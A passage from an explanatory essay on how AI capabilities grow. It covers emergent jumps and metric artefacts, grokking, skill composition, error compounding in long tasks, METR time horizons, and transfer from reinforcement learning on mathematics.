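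The BIG-Bench evidence is weaker than it looks. The 92% figure would mean little if most of the tests used those two kinds of marking anyway. The researchers also searched for jumps with a formula that divides the total rise in score by the typical step from one model to the next. For four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is 85 ÷ 10, or 8.5. If the middle two had scored 5.1% and 5.2%, it would be about 850. Most people would call both a jump, but the formula gives a much higher result when scores were nearly flat beforehand.

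Schaeffer also went further in public than the paper does. In an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), he suggested that people could perhaps set aside this particular worry about AI. The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, and it warns readers not to conclude that language models cannot have such abilities.

### Jumps that survive a continuous measure

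If scoring fully explained the jumps, they should all disappear once researchers measure the probabilities directly. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, using more than 30 models they trained from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by loss instead of size and found that models with the same loss did about equally well on tests, regardless of size.

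Scores on eight of the twelve tests improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, a set of mathematical word problems, and the same problems in Chinese), models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Because loss falls smoothly as models grow, a threshold in loss would produce a threshold in size, though a smaller model trained on more text could reach that loss before a larger one.

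When Du and colleagues then replaced right-or-wrong marking on the two exams with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, the threshold remained. It seemed to disappear under another continuous measure, the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth (lower is better). But the Brier score can improve even when a model gets no better at identifying correct answers. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random and puts all its probability on its guess averages 1.5. A model that gives each option a probability of 1/4 scores (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75. So a model can halve its Brier score by becoming less overconfident. None of the models above the loss threshold did better than 0.75.

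This also weakens one of Schaeffer and colleagues' results. They found that LaMDA's jumps on BIG-Bench disappeared when they replaced multiple-choice marking with the Brier score. Some of that smooth improvement may have come from falling overconfidence.

Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, with scores rising gradually once the loss was below 2.2. The four tests shared this threshold, but they amount to two kinds of task in two languages, so the shared threshold is weak evidence that one underlying change improved everything. The 2.2 figure also can't be applied to other models, because loss depends on the text and on how the developers divide it into tokens.

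*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) offers a reason why even a continuous measure might stay flat and then rise. Wu and Lo ran 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the easiest questions rose, dipped, and then rose again, while performance on the hardest fell before it rose. The two trends roughly cancelled out for a while, and overall performance began to rise sharply when performance on the easy questions started improving again.

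One of the hard questions shows how a model can get worse by learning more. It asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave only 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", the lowest of the four options. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the word "doesn't" in the question. They had apparently learned something about heat before they could handle the negation.

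Some of this pattern may come from the sorting, because Wu and Lo ranked the questions by how well the small models did on them. Models that become more confident without becoming more accurate will score higher on the questions they get right and lower on the rest, and the ranking separates those two sets of questions. The unsorted results don't have this problem. Under Wu and Lo's continuous measure, the jump remained on MMLU and an arithmetic test but disappeared on a Persian-language test. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites further evidence of emergence under continuous measures, from Steinhardt and colleagues.

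### Sudden changes within one training run

Finished models come in widely spaced sizes, so researchers can look more closely by saving copies of a single model as it trains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on the internal workings of neural networks. The example of sudden change that researchers understand best is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and learns the rule behind them much later.

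Addition on a clock face shows how a test score can jump suddenly. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, and there are 144 possible sums. Suppose a researcher trains a small network on half of them and keeps the other half for testing. The network soon gets every training sum right but little more than one in twelve of the test sums, because it has only memorised answers. The researcher keeps training, and long after the network has learned all the training sums, its test score jumps to nearly 100%.

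Researchers who examined networks like this found that the networks had learned to treat each number as an angle and to add by rotating. The method uses trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, and it works for sums that were not in the training data. It had been forming during the long plateau, while memorised answers still dominated the output. Training also favoured small weights, and rotation needs less weight than a long list of memorised answers, so it eventually replaced them. The score changed suddenly even though the method had developed gradually. Language models train on far more varied data and make far fewer passes over it, and nobody has shown that the numerical findings carry over to them.

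Language models can change suddenly during training. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model can predict C using induction heads, which are parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed it. Olsson and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues describe, found that these heads formed in a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and that the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text in the same window. The researchers measured this improvement by subtracting the loss on the 50th token from the loss on the 500th, so no pass mark can have created the jump. They also changed the network's design to make induction heads easier to form. Single-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never acquired, and deeper models gained it sooner.

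*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* linked the timing of new abilities to a model's random initial weights. The study followed ten copies of each of five small models, with 14 to 410 million weights. Some of the smallest copies never learned a simple repetition task, but all ten copies of the two largest models did. In the run that the paper plots, the probability of the right token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. The researchers recovered most of the improvement by imposing the attention patterns (which determine how much each token draws on the others) of up to 16 heads from the later version on the earlier one. This is good evidence that those patterns were what the earlier version lacked, though the models were very small and each task consisted of a single example.

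Averages can hide this kind of luck. If three copies in ten master a task and the other seven fail completely, the average is 30%, a score that no copy gets. The average may rise smoothly with size while every model either succeeds or fails, and a developer who trains one very large model sees only one of these outcomes. How much luck matters in practice is less clear. Barez and colleagues cite work by van der Wal and colleagues in which most runs acquired abilities at similar stages and only some differed substantially.

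Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report that a very small model trained to predict Shakespeare one character at a time shifted abruptly from producing fragments to producing whole words. The shift was not visible in its loss curve. But a word is correct only if every letter is correct, so the p^L effect could again explain at least part of the shift.

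Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. The clearest cases of such changes so far involve small skills, such as copying a pattern, rather than the broad exam scores that attracted attention in 2022.

### When all-or-nothing scoring is right

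Calling a jump in exact-match scores an artefact assumes that partial success is worth something. It often is. A translation with one wrong word in ten is usually readable, so an exact-match score that rises from 0.1% to 35% badly misrepresents how the translator improved. But partial success is worthless in some tasks. A program that exploits a software flaw, for example, may fail completely because of one wrong memory address. For such tasks, the steep curve accurately describes what the model's user would experience, even if the model itself improved smoothly. The effect is stronger for longer tasks, which have more places to go wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this when they write that the best measure arguably depends on human preferences, which may have thresholds of their own.

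Repeated attempts can make a model dangerous sooner. A model with a 0.5 chance of getting each of ten parts right succeeds at the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. A thousand independent attempts would give it a 62% chance of at least one success. If failed attempts take little effort and carry little risk, and the attacker can recognise success, the model is already useful while its exact-match score still rounds to zero.

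The same series of models could become useful to experts gradually and to novices quite suddenly, because an expert may be able to find and fix the one part of an output that is wrong. This is a reason for testers to record both partial-credit scores, to detect progress early, and all-or-nothing scores over a realistic number of attempts, to judge whether the models are already dangerous.

### Predicting a jump

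If a jump comes only from the scoring, it should be predictable. A forecaster could measure per-token accuracy in small models, extend the curve to a larger one, and raise the result to the power of the answer's length in tokens. The last step magnifies any error, though. If the forecast for per-token accuracy is 0.9, give or take 0.03, the forecast chance of getting a ten-token answer right ranges from 25% to 48%.

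In 2024, Snell and colleagues tried a different method. They fine-tuned small models, giving them extra training on the task in question, which made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They then fitted a curve to how far the threshold moved with different amounts of extra training data, and used it to predict when the ability would appear. Barez and colleagues say the method can predict whether an ability will have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much computation, but they give no error rate. That range is useful but short, since PaLM, which passed the word-meaning test, used about eight times as much computation as GPT-3.

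Wu and Lo made forecasts by fitting separate curves to their easy and hard questions, using only models from before the jump. They then averaged the curves and converted the result into accuracy. On three tests, this method predicted the rise better than the usual S-shaped curve did. However, they located the start of the jump by eye on a graph that already included it, and chose the shapes of their curves after seeing the trends, neither of which a forecaster working in advance could do.

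Signs inside the network might give earlier warning, as the rotation method did in grokking, but researchers knew what to look for only because they had already worked out how the finished network added. Barez and colleagues say that nearly all the evidence for such early warnings is similarly retrospective, and they describe genuine forecasting of safety-relevant abilities as underdeveloped. Jones and colleagues made longer-range forecasts, using a small sample of queries to estimate how often a model would produce rare harmful outputs over up to a thousand times more queries. This helps with an existing model but does not predict what the next one will be able to do.

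### Suddenness and generality

A sudden change can produce a very narrow ability. The network that learned clock addition went from memorising answers to using a rule that covers every sum, but it couldn't do anything else. Broad ability can also arrive smoothly. Wei and colleagues point out that GPT-3 set a record on a trivia test, and PaLM on three tests of arithmetic reasoning, beating systems trained specifically for those tasks. The two models' scores on these tests had risen along smooth, predictable curves.

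The dispute over scoring can't establish whether models have a general reasoning ability. Schaeffer says in the Stanford HAI article that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", but a smooth rise in p could come from one compact method or from thousands of separate tricks. Havlík complains that arguments about metrics and loss thresholds miss the real nature of emergence, which he says lies in changes inside the network. His complaint is fair when the question is generality, but anyone deciding how often to test a growing model for hacking ability still needs to know whether its scores might jump.

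Michaud and colleagues have proposed that models learn many small skills, each abruptly, and that the overall loss curve looks smooth because the skills arrive at different times. If so, Ngo's account of gradual growth could be correct for a model as a whole but wrong for almost any single skill.

Soares's sharp left turn would require abilities in many fields to take off together. The jumps of 2022 were scattered, and among the tests that Wei and colleagues list for models given only a few examples, the computation at which the ability appeared varies almost 200-fold. The common threshold that Du and colleagues found is closer to what Soares describes, but scores on eight of their twelve tests had been improving all along. His prediction concerns systems far more capable than any of these, so the results don't refute it, but they give it little support.

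## How separate skills combine and how small errors limit long tasks

Even if a model learns its skills separately and gradually, it might combine them to do things nobody trained it to do. Ten thousand skills make about 50 million pairs, and far more sets of three or four. But most risk-relevant capabilities also require getting through a long series of steps without a fatal mistake, as an intruder must.

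### Arora and Goyal's theory

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that models acquire combinations of skills almost as easily as the individual skills. They start from the fact that ordinary text requires several skills at once. One of their examples is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader needs grammar, a grasp of cause and effect, and some knowledge of councils and demonstrations.

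A model that misunderstands "they" will often predict the surrounding text badly too, which raises its loss. Some loss is unavoidable because most sentences could continue in many ways. The rest, called excess loss, comes from the model's misunderstandings. Under the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, a model with ten times the weights and ten times the training text has about half the excess loss. They assume that mistakes on comprehension questions, such as "Who feared violence?", fall at the same rate.

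Arora and Goyal then assume that each passage requires a handful of randomly chosen skills. Suppose the model misunderstands 10% of passages. If many skills had high error rates, those skills would have to appear in the misunderstood passages far more often than random mixing allows. This lets them prove guarantees of the form "at least 80% of skills go wrong in at most 16% of the passages that need them".

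If a larger model misunderstands only 5% of passages and the passages are joined in pairs, at most 10% of the pairs contain an error. That is the same rate as for the smaller model's single passages, but each pair calls for twice as many skills. The proof's guarantee for the smaller model on single skills therefore holds for the larger model on pairs of skills, and halving the excess loss again extends it to sets of four. In Arora and Goyal's example, a model that handles single skills well after training on 10 billion tokens would handle most sets of eight after 10 trillion. A list of 10,000 skills has more than 10²⁷ such sets, so the model can have seen only a tiny fraction of them.

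The gluing is also the proof's weak point, because it adds no question about how the two passages relate. The proof therefore shows that a more accurate model gets several skills right together, but not that it can use one skill to help with another. A student who makes few mistakes in French or chemistry will pass an exam in both, but may still be unable to follow a chemistry lecture in French. The guarantee also covers only text like the training text. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as finance and science, but cannot predict how fast errors fall within each. A combination of skills that matters for catastrophic risk may be rare in all of them.

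### The Skill-Mix test

Later in 2023, Arora and Goyal helped to turn the idea into a test, *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). The researchers listed 101 language skills that Wikipedia covers, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each question, they picked k skills and a topic at random and asked a model to write at most k − 1 sentences on the topic, using all k skills. One question combined self-serving bias, metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics with the topic of duelling. GPT-4 wrote as a boastful duellist whose victory "in this dance with steel" was as certain as an object's fall. It used one sentence too many, but fixed this when asked to check its answer. The researchers themselves took over seven minutes per question on the four-skill test.

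The table shows how often each model earned full marks in the best of three attempts, with GPT-4 as the grader. In the stricter version, the researchers left out 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text named it.

| Skills to combine | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 94% | 95% |
| 3 | 20% | 68% | 66% |
| 4 | 8% | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | 4% | 36% | 12% |
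| 6 | not tested | 29% | 8% |

GPT-4 might have copied some of these combinations from its training data. A list of 1,000 skills would yield about 8 trillion sets of five, too many for most of them to have appeared in any corpus. But the real list was much shorter. The stricter version had 84 skills and 100 topics, which give about 3 billion combinations of five skills and a topic, and Yu and colleagues put the training text at up to 50 billion sentences. The argument therefore also needs the skills to be rare. They estimated that an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of sentences and an average topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics appear independently of one another, the expected number of times that the corpus contains a given combination is at most

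0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07.

So at most about 7% of the combinations should appear in the corpus. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12%, so over a third of its successes were new. With six skills, the expected number drops to 0.001, but GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so nearly all of those successes were new.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 could do more than repeat combinations it had read, but Yu and colleagues verified independence only for pairs of skills. They also took their frequencies from RedPajama, an open collection of text, because GPT-4's own training data are secret. GPT-4 also graded its own work. In a small trial, five language researchers' grades differed from one another by more than their average differed from GPT-4's, so GPT-4 was a reasonable grader of a rather subjective test.

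The skills in such a text may also barely interact. A metaphor about duelling doesn't have to be exactly right for the syllogism in the next sentence to work.

### Tasks in which each step depends on the last

In long multiplication, one wrong digit makes every later step that uses it wrong. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at problems of the sizes in its training data but failed at larger ones, even when the training examples showed all the working.

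The model seemed to be matching fragments of calculations from its training, since it did better when the partial calculations a problem needed had appeared there. When it multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, 82% of its correct answers came with a mistake in the working, so it can't have reached those answers by following the working. Dziri and colleagues suggested that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, may be fundamentally limited on such tasks.

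Later models have weakened that conclusion. A harness can now pass plain multiplication to a calculator, so more informative tests chain together problems that need reasoning. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked mathematics problems so that a model needed the answer to one before it could solve the next. A model with 4 billion weights solved 40% of chains of three after practising on separate problems, and 69% after practising on chains of two. The same change raised a 30-billion-weight model's score from 58% to 78%. GPT-3 could not make this kind of step from shorter to longer problems in 2023, although the larger model here still failed on about a fifth of the chains.

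Much longer chains are possible when a program checks every step, as Lean does for formal proofs.

### Teaching a model to chain functions

Models are trained on so much ordinary mathematics in pre-training that it is hard to tell whether later training taught them to combine skills or only brought out an ability they already had. To avoid this problem, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used 25 functions that alter strings of letters, with meaningless names such as func_16. One function deletes repeated letters and another reverses the string, so applying both in turn changes "hello" to "helo" and then to "oleh".

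A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, first learned each function on its own. The researchers then hid the definitions and trained some copies of the model by reinforcement learning and another by imitation, using correct solutions the model itself had produced. The test chains used functions that had not appeared in this second round of training.

| Second round of training | Accuracy on chains of two | Accuracy on chains of three |
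|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near zero |
| Imitation on chains of two | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on chains of two | 64% | 27% |

The copy trained by reinforcement learning on chains of two also solved about 15% of chains of four. Before this training, more than half of the model's answers to chains of three ignored the chaining. Afterwards none did, and the most common mistake was misapplying a single function.

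The ability to chain also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on three-number problems rose from about 17% to 35%, although the model had learned chaining only on strings. A copy that had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) may help explain why imitation did so badly. The study tested five components of reasoning separately, including calculation, recalling facts and listing all possible cases. Models that learned by imitation became very good at one or two components and worse than before at others, while reinforcement learning kept the components in balance.

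Reinforcement learning doesn't always teach a model to combine skills. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a smaller model to do arithmetic with disguised numbers, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. The model improved only if its earlier training had included some chains of two. In their other experiments, most of the gain came from learning which of two familiar methods suited a problem. A model that never succeeds earns no reward to learn from. This may be why Yuan and colleagues got different results, since they began with chains of two, which their model could already solve occasionally.

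Training a model on separate skills is a poor substitute for training it on combinations of them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on separate mathematical skills above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined those skills. Accuracy did not improve on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that transfer works better in the other direction, since training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

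A model that has learned to combine steps may still do so unevenly. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that reinforcement learning on Countdown helped a model solve problems with more numbers and with unfamiliar forms of expression. But the model remained weak on expressions that nest most of the operations on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

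A model therefore seems able to learn to combine skills from narrow training, then apply that ability to other skills it already has. A benchmark that tests skills separately could easily miss this change. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, a copy of the model that scored about 90% on single functions could solve almost no chains of three.

### Reliability and the length of a task

Once a model can follow a chain, the length of the chains it can complete depends on how rarely it slips. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ, as with exact-match scores. To find the length at which half of attempts succeed, set this equal to one half:

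pⁿ = 0.5, so n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

If errors are independent and any error fails the task, a system with 99% reliability per step has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% reliability, that length rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to 6,931. On a benchmark of single steps, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% would be a gain of less than one percentage point, and users might already have dismissed the benchmark as too easy. Improving a narrow, measurable skill can therefore let a system finish much longer tasks without Soares's general core or any other new kind of ability.

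Real steps are rarely independent. Yuan and colleagues' results allow a rough test. Their best model solved 64% of chains of two functions. If the steps were independent, it would be 80% reliable on each function (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) and would solve 51% of chains of three and 41% of chains of four. It solved only 27% and about 15%. Some of the functions lengthen the string, so later steps were probably harder.

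When tasks differ in difficulty, a model can complete more of them than its average reliability per step would suggest. For example, a model that gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its 100-step tasks and 90% on the other half would complete about 45% of the tasks, nearly all of them from the easier half. Averaging the two reliabilities and assuming independence would predict a success rate of only 0.6%.

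Error correction can matter more than either of these. If a model makes errors on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of them, 0.1% of steps end in a lasting error. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time then rises from 69 steps without correction to 693 with it.

Dziri and colleagues calculated how often a model succeeds at long tasks if it can recover from an error at any later step. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong and c the chance, at each later step, that the model recovers. As the task gets longer, the chance of success approaches a limit of at most c / (c + ε). They assumed that models recover only by luck, which makes c tiny, and concluded that long tasks would almost always fail. But a model that runs software tests and fixes the errors they reveal doesn't depend on luck. If ε is 1% and c is 9%, the limit is 90%, so there is no task length at which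 half of attempts fail.

This reasoning assumes that the model can notice its mistakes and undo them. An intruder can't undo setting off an alarm, and a technician who contaminates the only sample can't restore it. The proof checker Lean flags a faulty step at once, but a poor choice of research question may go unnoticed for months. As models become more reliable, the length of the tasks they can complete should therefore grow most in software and formal mathematics, and less where mistakes are permanent or hard to notice.

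### METR's time horizons

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) the research organisation METR proposed measuring a task's length by how long it takes people. METR timed experts on software and research tasks, then tested AI models on the same tasks, with about eight attempts per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

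In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, about two hours for OpenAI's o3, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three months since 2024. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Its author had expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. These figures are from early 2026, and developers have since released stronger models.

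Under the reliability formula, such progress could look small on a benchmark of short tasks. If errors were equally likely in every minute of human work, GPT-4 would have made an error in about 18% of minutes and Opus 4.5 in about 0.2%. Scores on one-minute tasks would have risen from 82% to 99.8%, while the horizon grew 90-fold.

METR's tasks come from software and research, but its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other work, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR notes that AI abilities vary greatly between types of task, and that much of its data for other fields is less robust. Reliability alone could produce large differences. A model that made one lasting error per thousand steps in code, but one per hundred when reading a screen, could handle tasks ten times as long in code. A 12-hour horizon in software is therefore poor evidence that a model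 could do 12 hours of laboratory work.

The longest horizons are also the least certain. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those, estimating the rest. Its 95% range for Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to over 12 hours. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR says in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it needs much longer tasks to keep up with the models.

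Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most jobs, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks an 80% horizon as well. If errors are independent, a model that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under four hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about ten minutes. But an attacker who can keep trying may need a success rate much lower than 50%. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so a model's failures may not mean that a person would have done better. One contributor to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, judges from noisy data that by the time of Claude Opus 4.5, models' success rate fell no more steeply with task length than people's did.

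Human completion time is hard to interpret as evidence of generality, mainly because it reflects both how many steps a task has and how hard they are. A task may take a person eight hours because it has hundreds of easy steps or because it depends on one idea that is hard to find. Greater care helps a model complete the easy steps but not find the idea. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better logical reasoning and tool use. Of these, only better reasoning would be direct evidence that models are becoming able to solve harder kinds of problems.

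## What training on checkable problems carries over to other tasks

Much recent training in reasoning uses reinforcement learning on checkable problems, mostly from mathematics and programming. If the gains spread to other fields, developers may be building risk-relevant capabilities that they never trained for. Since 2025, researchers have tested this many times by training open models on one subject and evaluating them on others, with conflicting results.

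### The training loop

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version of the training. At each step the model receives 512 problems and writes 16 answers to each, with up to 16,384 tokens per answer. A program checks each final answer against the known one and scores it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A widely used method called GRPO then subtracts the average score for the problem from each answer's score. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so a right answer counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25, before some rescaling. GRPO then adjusts the model's weights to make the right answers slightly more probable and the wrong ones slightly less. After 200 steps the model has written about 1.6 million answers.

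The model isn't shown worked solutions, so it learns only from its own attempts. If all 16 answers to a problem fail, or all succeed, every answer gets the average score and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem will fail all 16 attempts 98% of the time. The reward depends only on the final answer, so training reinforces everything in a successful response, including habits that didn't contribute to its success.

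### Two papers from 2025

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the loop adds abilities or only makes existing ones likelier. They compared models before and after training by Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p,

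Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@N for large N measures coverage, the share of problems the model solves at least once in N attempts. The two can move in opposite directions. If a test has two problems and the model solves each 10% of the time, its Pass@1 is 10% and its Pass@100 is over 99.9%. If training then raises the first probability to 90% and lowers the second to zero, Pass@1 rises to 45% but Pass@100 falls to 50%.

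Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models (the same models before this training) overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The researchers also read some of the base models' rare successes to check for lucky guesses, and most contained valid reasoning. They concluded that the base model sets an upper bound on what this training can achieve. Part of their evidence was that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, by contrast, raised both accuracy and coverage (the share of problems solved at least once in many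 attempts).

Three months later, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. They reported in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that most of the models that did well in mathematics had not improved in other fields. Gains carried over better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained by imitation. To check this, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on mathematics alone with each method. Its average mathematics score rose from 28% to 54% with reinforcement learning and to 50% with imitation. On a programming test, reinforcement learning raised its score from 30% to 41%, while imitation lowered it to 22%.

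These findings are compatible, because training could make a model more reliable at using abilities it already had, and do so in several fields at once. Transfer by itself therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything new.

### The same training on two models

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, although Gemma slipped from 14.0% to 13.8% on one of the four mathematics tests. Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on 8 of 14 tests and Gemma on only 4. On 8 of the 14, one model improved and the other got worse. The table shows some of the scores.

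| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5% | 87.4% | 80.9% | 82.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% | 35.3% | 30.5% | 30.8% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0% | 23.6% | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4% | 47.3% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
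| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

The comparison shows that a gain in mathematics is not enough to predict whether scores on other tasks will rise or fall. It doesn't isolate the effect of model family, because Gemma had already been through Google's post-training and Qwen had not. Both models' scores also fell on two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests correctly, Qwen's by about eight points on each.

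Some of these changes are in habits more than abilities. One ToolUse question asks for five facts about axolotls, and the base Qwen model made a single request to the right tool. After training, the model made the same request but then invented further conversation and repeated the request, so its answer was marked wrong. Long responses help in mathematics, which may be how it picked up the habit.

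Answer format can also distort measured gains. Huan and colleagues' base model scored 10.7% on ACPBench before training and 65.4% after, but Cheng and colleagues measured the same base model at 54.3%. Most of the gain that Huan and colleagues measured therefore probably came from the model learning to answer in a form that the marking program accepted. Training by imitation can have the opposite effect. After Cheng and colleagues trained both models to imitate mathematics solutions, each scored 0.0% on HaluEval, a test of yes-or-no questions on which guessing would score about 50%. The models had presumably stopped giving answers that the program could read.

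### Coverage can grow or shrink

Cheng and colleagues then had each model answer every problem in six benchmarks 1,024 times. Higher Pass@1 often came with lower Pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had found, but there were clear exceptions.

| Model and test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
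| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1% | 20.5% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Coverage rose most on BoxNet, a planning task that involves moving coloured boxes to matching targets. The base models rarely solved it.

The AIME results (from an American mathematics competition) are much weaker evidence, because each year's test has only 30 problems. Qwen's drop on the 2024 test comes from two problems. The base model solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once, while the trained model never solved either. These differences could easily be luck, since even a model that fails 1,024 times in a row may have a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

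Pass@1024 is almost uninformative on a multiple-choice test. The base Qwen model reached 100% on GPQA Diamond, but random guessing among four options would get 99% of the questions right at least once in 16 attempts.

Programming offers better evidence, because a program rarely passes a set of tests by luck. One CodeContests problem is to compute the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. A version trained on mathematics and 5,000 programming problems failed every time, because all its programs ran too slowly. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the trained version succeeded 74 times and the base model never did. Across the whole benchmark, training raised Pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, from 20% to 32%. But the trained version failed to solve 22 problems that the base model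 had solved, and solved 12 that the base model had not.

Losses like these matter to anyone who can try repeatedly, such as an attacker looking for one working exploit. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts help most on problems that a model rarely solves. Training that improves a model's first answer can make it less useful to someone who can try many times.

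### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

To explain why the results vary so much, Cheng and colleagues compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after training on mathematics. Another language model sorted the answers by strategy, such as simplifying an equation or searching through every case. Across 16 answers to each question, the base model used an average of 3.24 strategies and the trained model used 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

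The 12.7% may overstate how many strategies are new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. A second batch of answers from the base model would also contain some strategies missing from the first, and the 12.7% would need to be compared with the percentage in that batch.

Cheng and colleagues' theory treats each answer as two stages, in which the model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. The chance of success is

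sum over valid strategies of P(picking the strategy) × P(right answer with that strategy).

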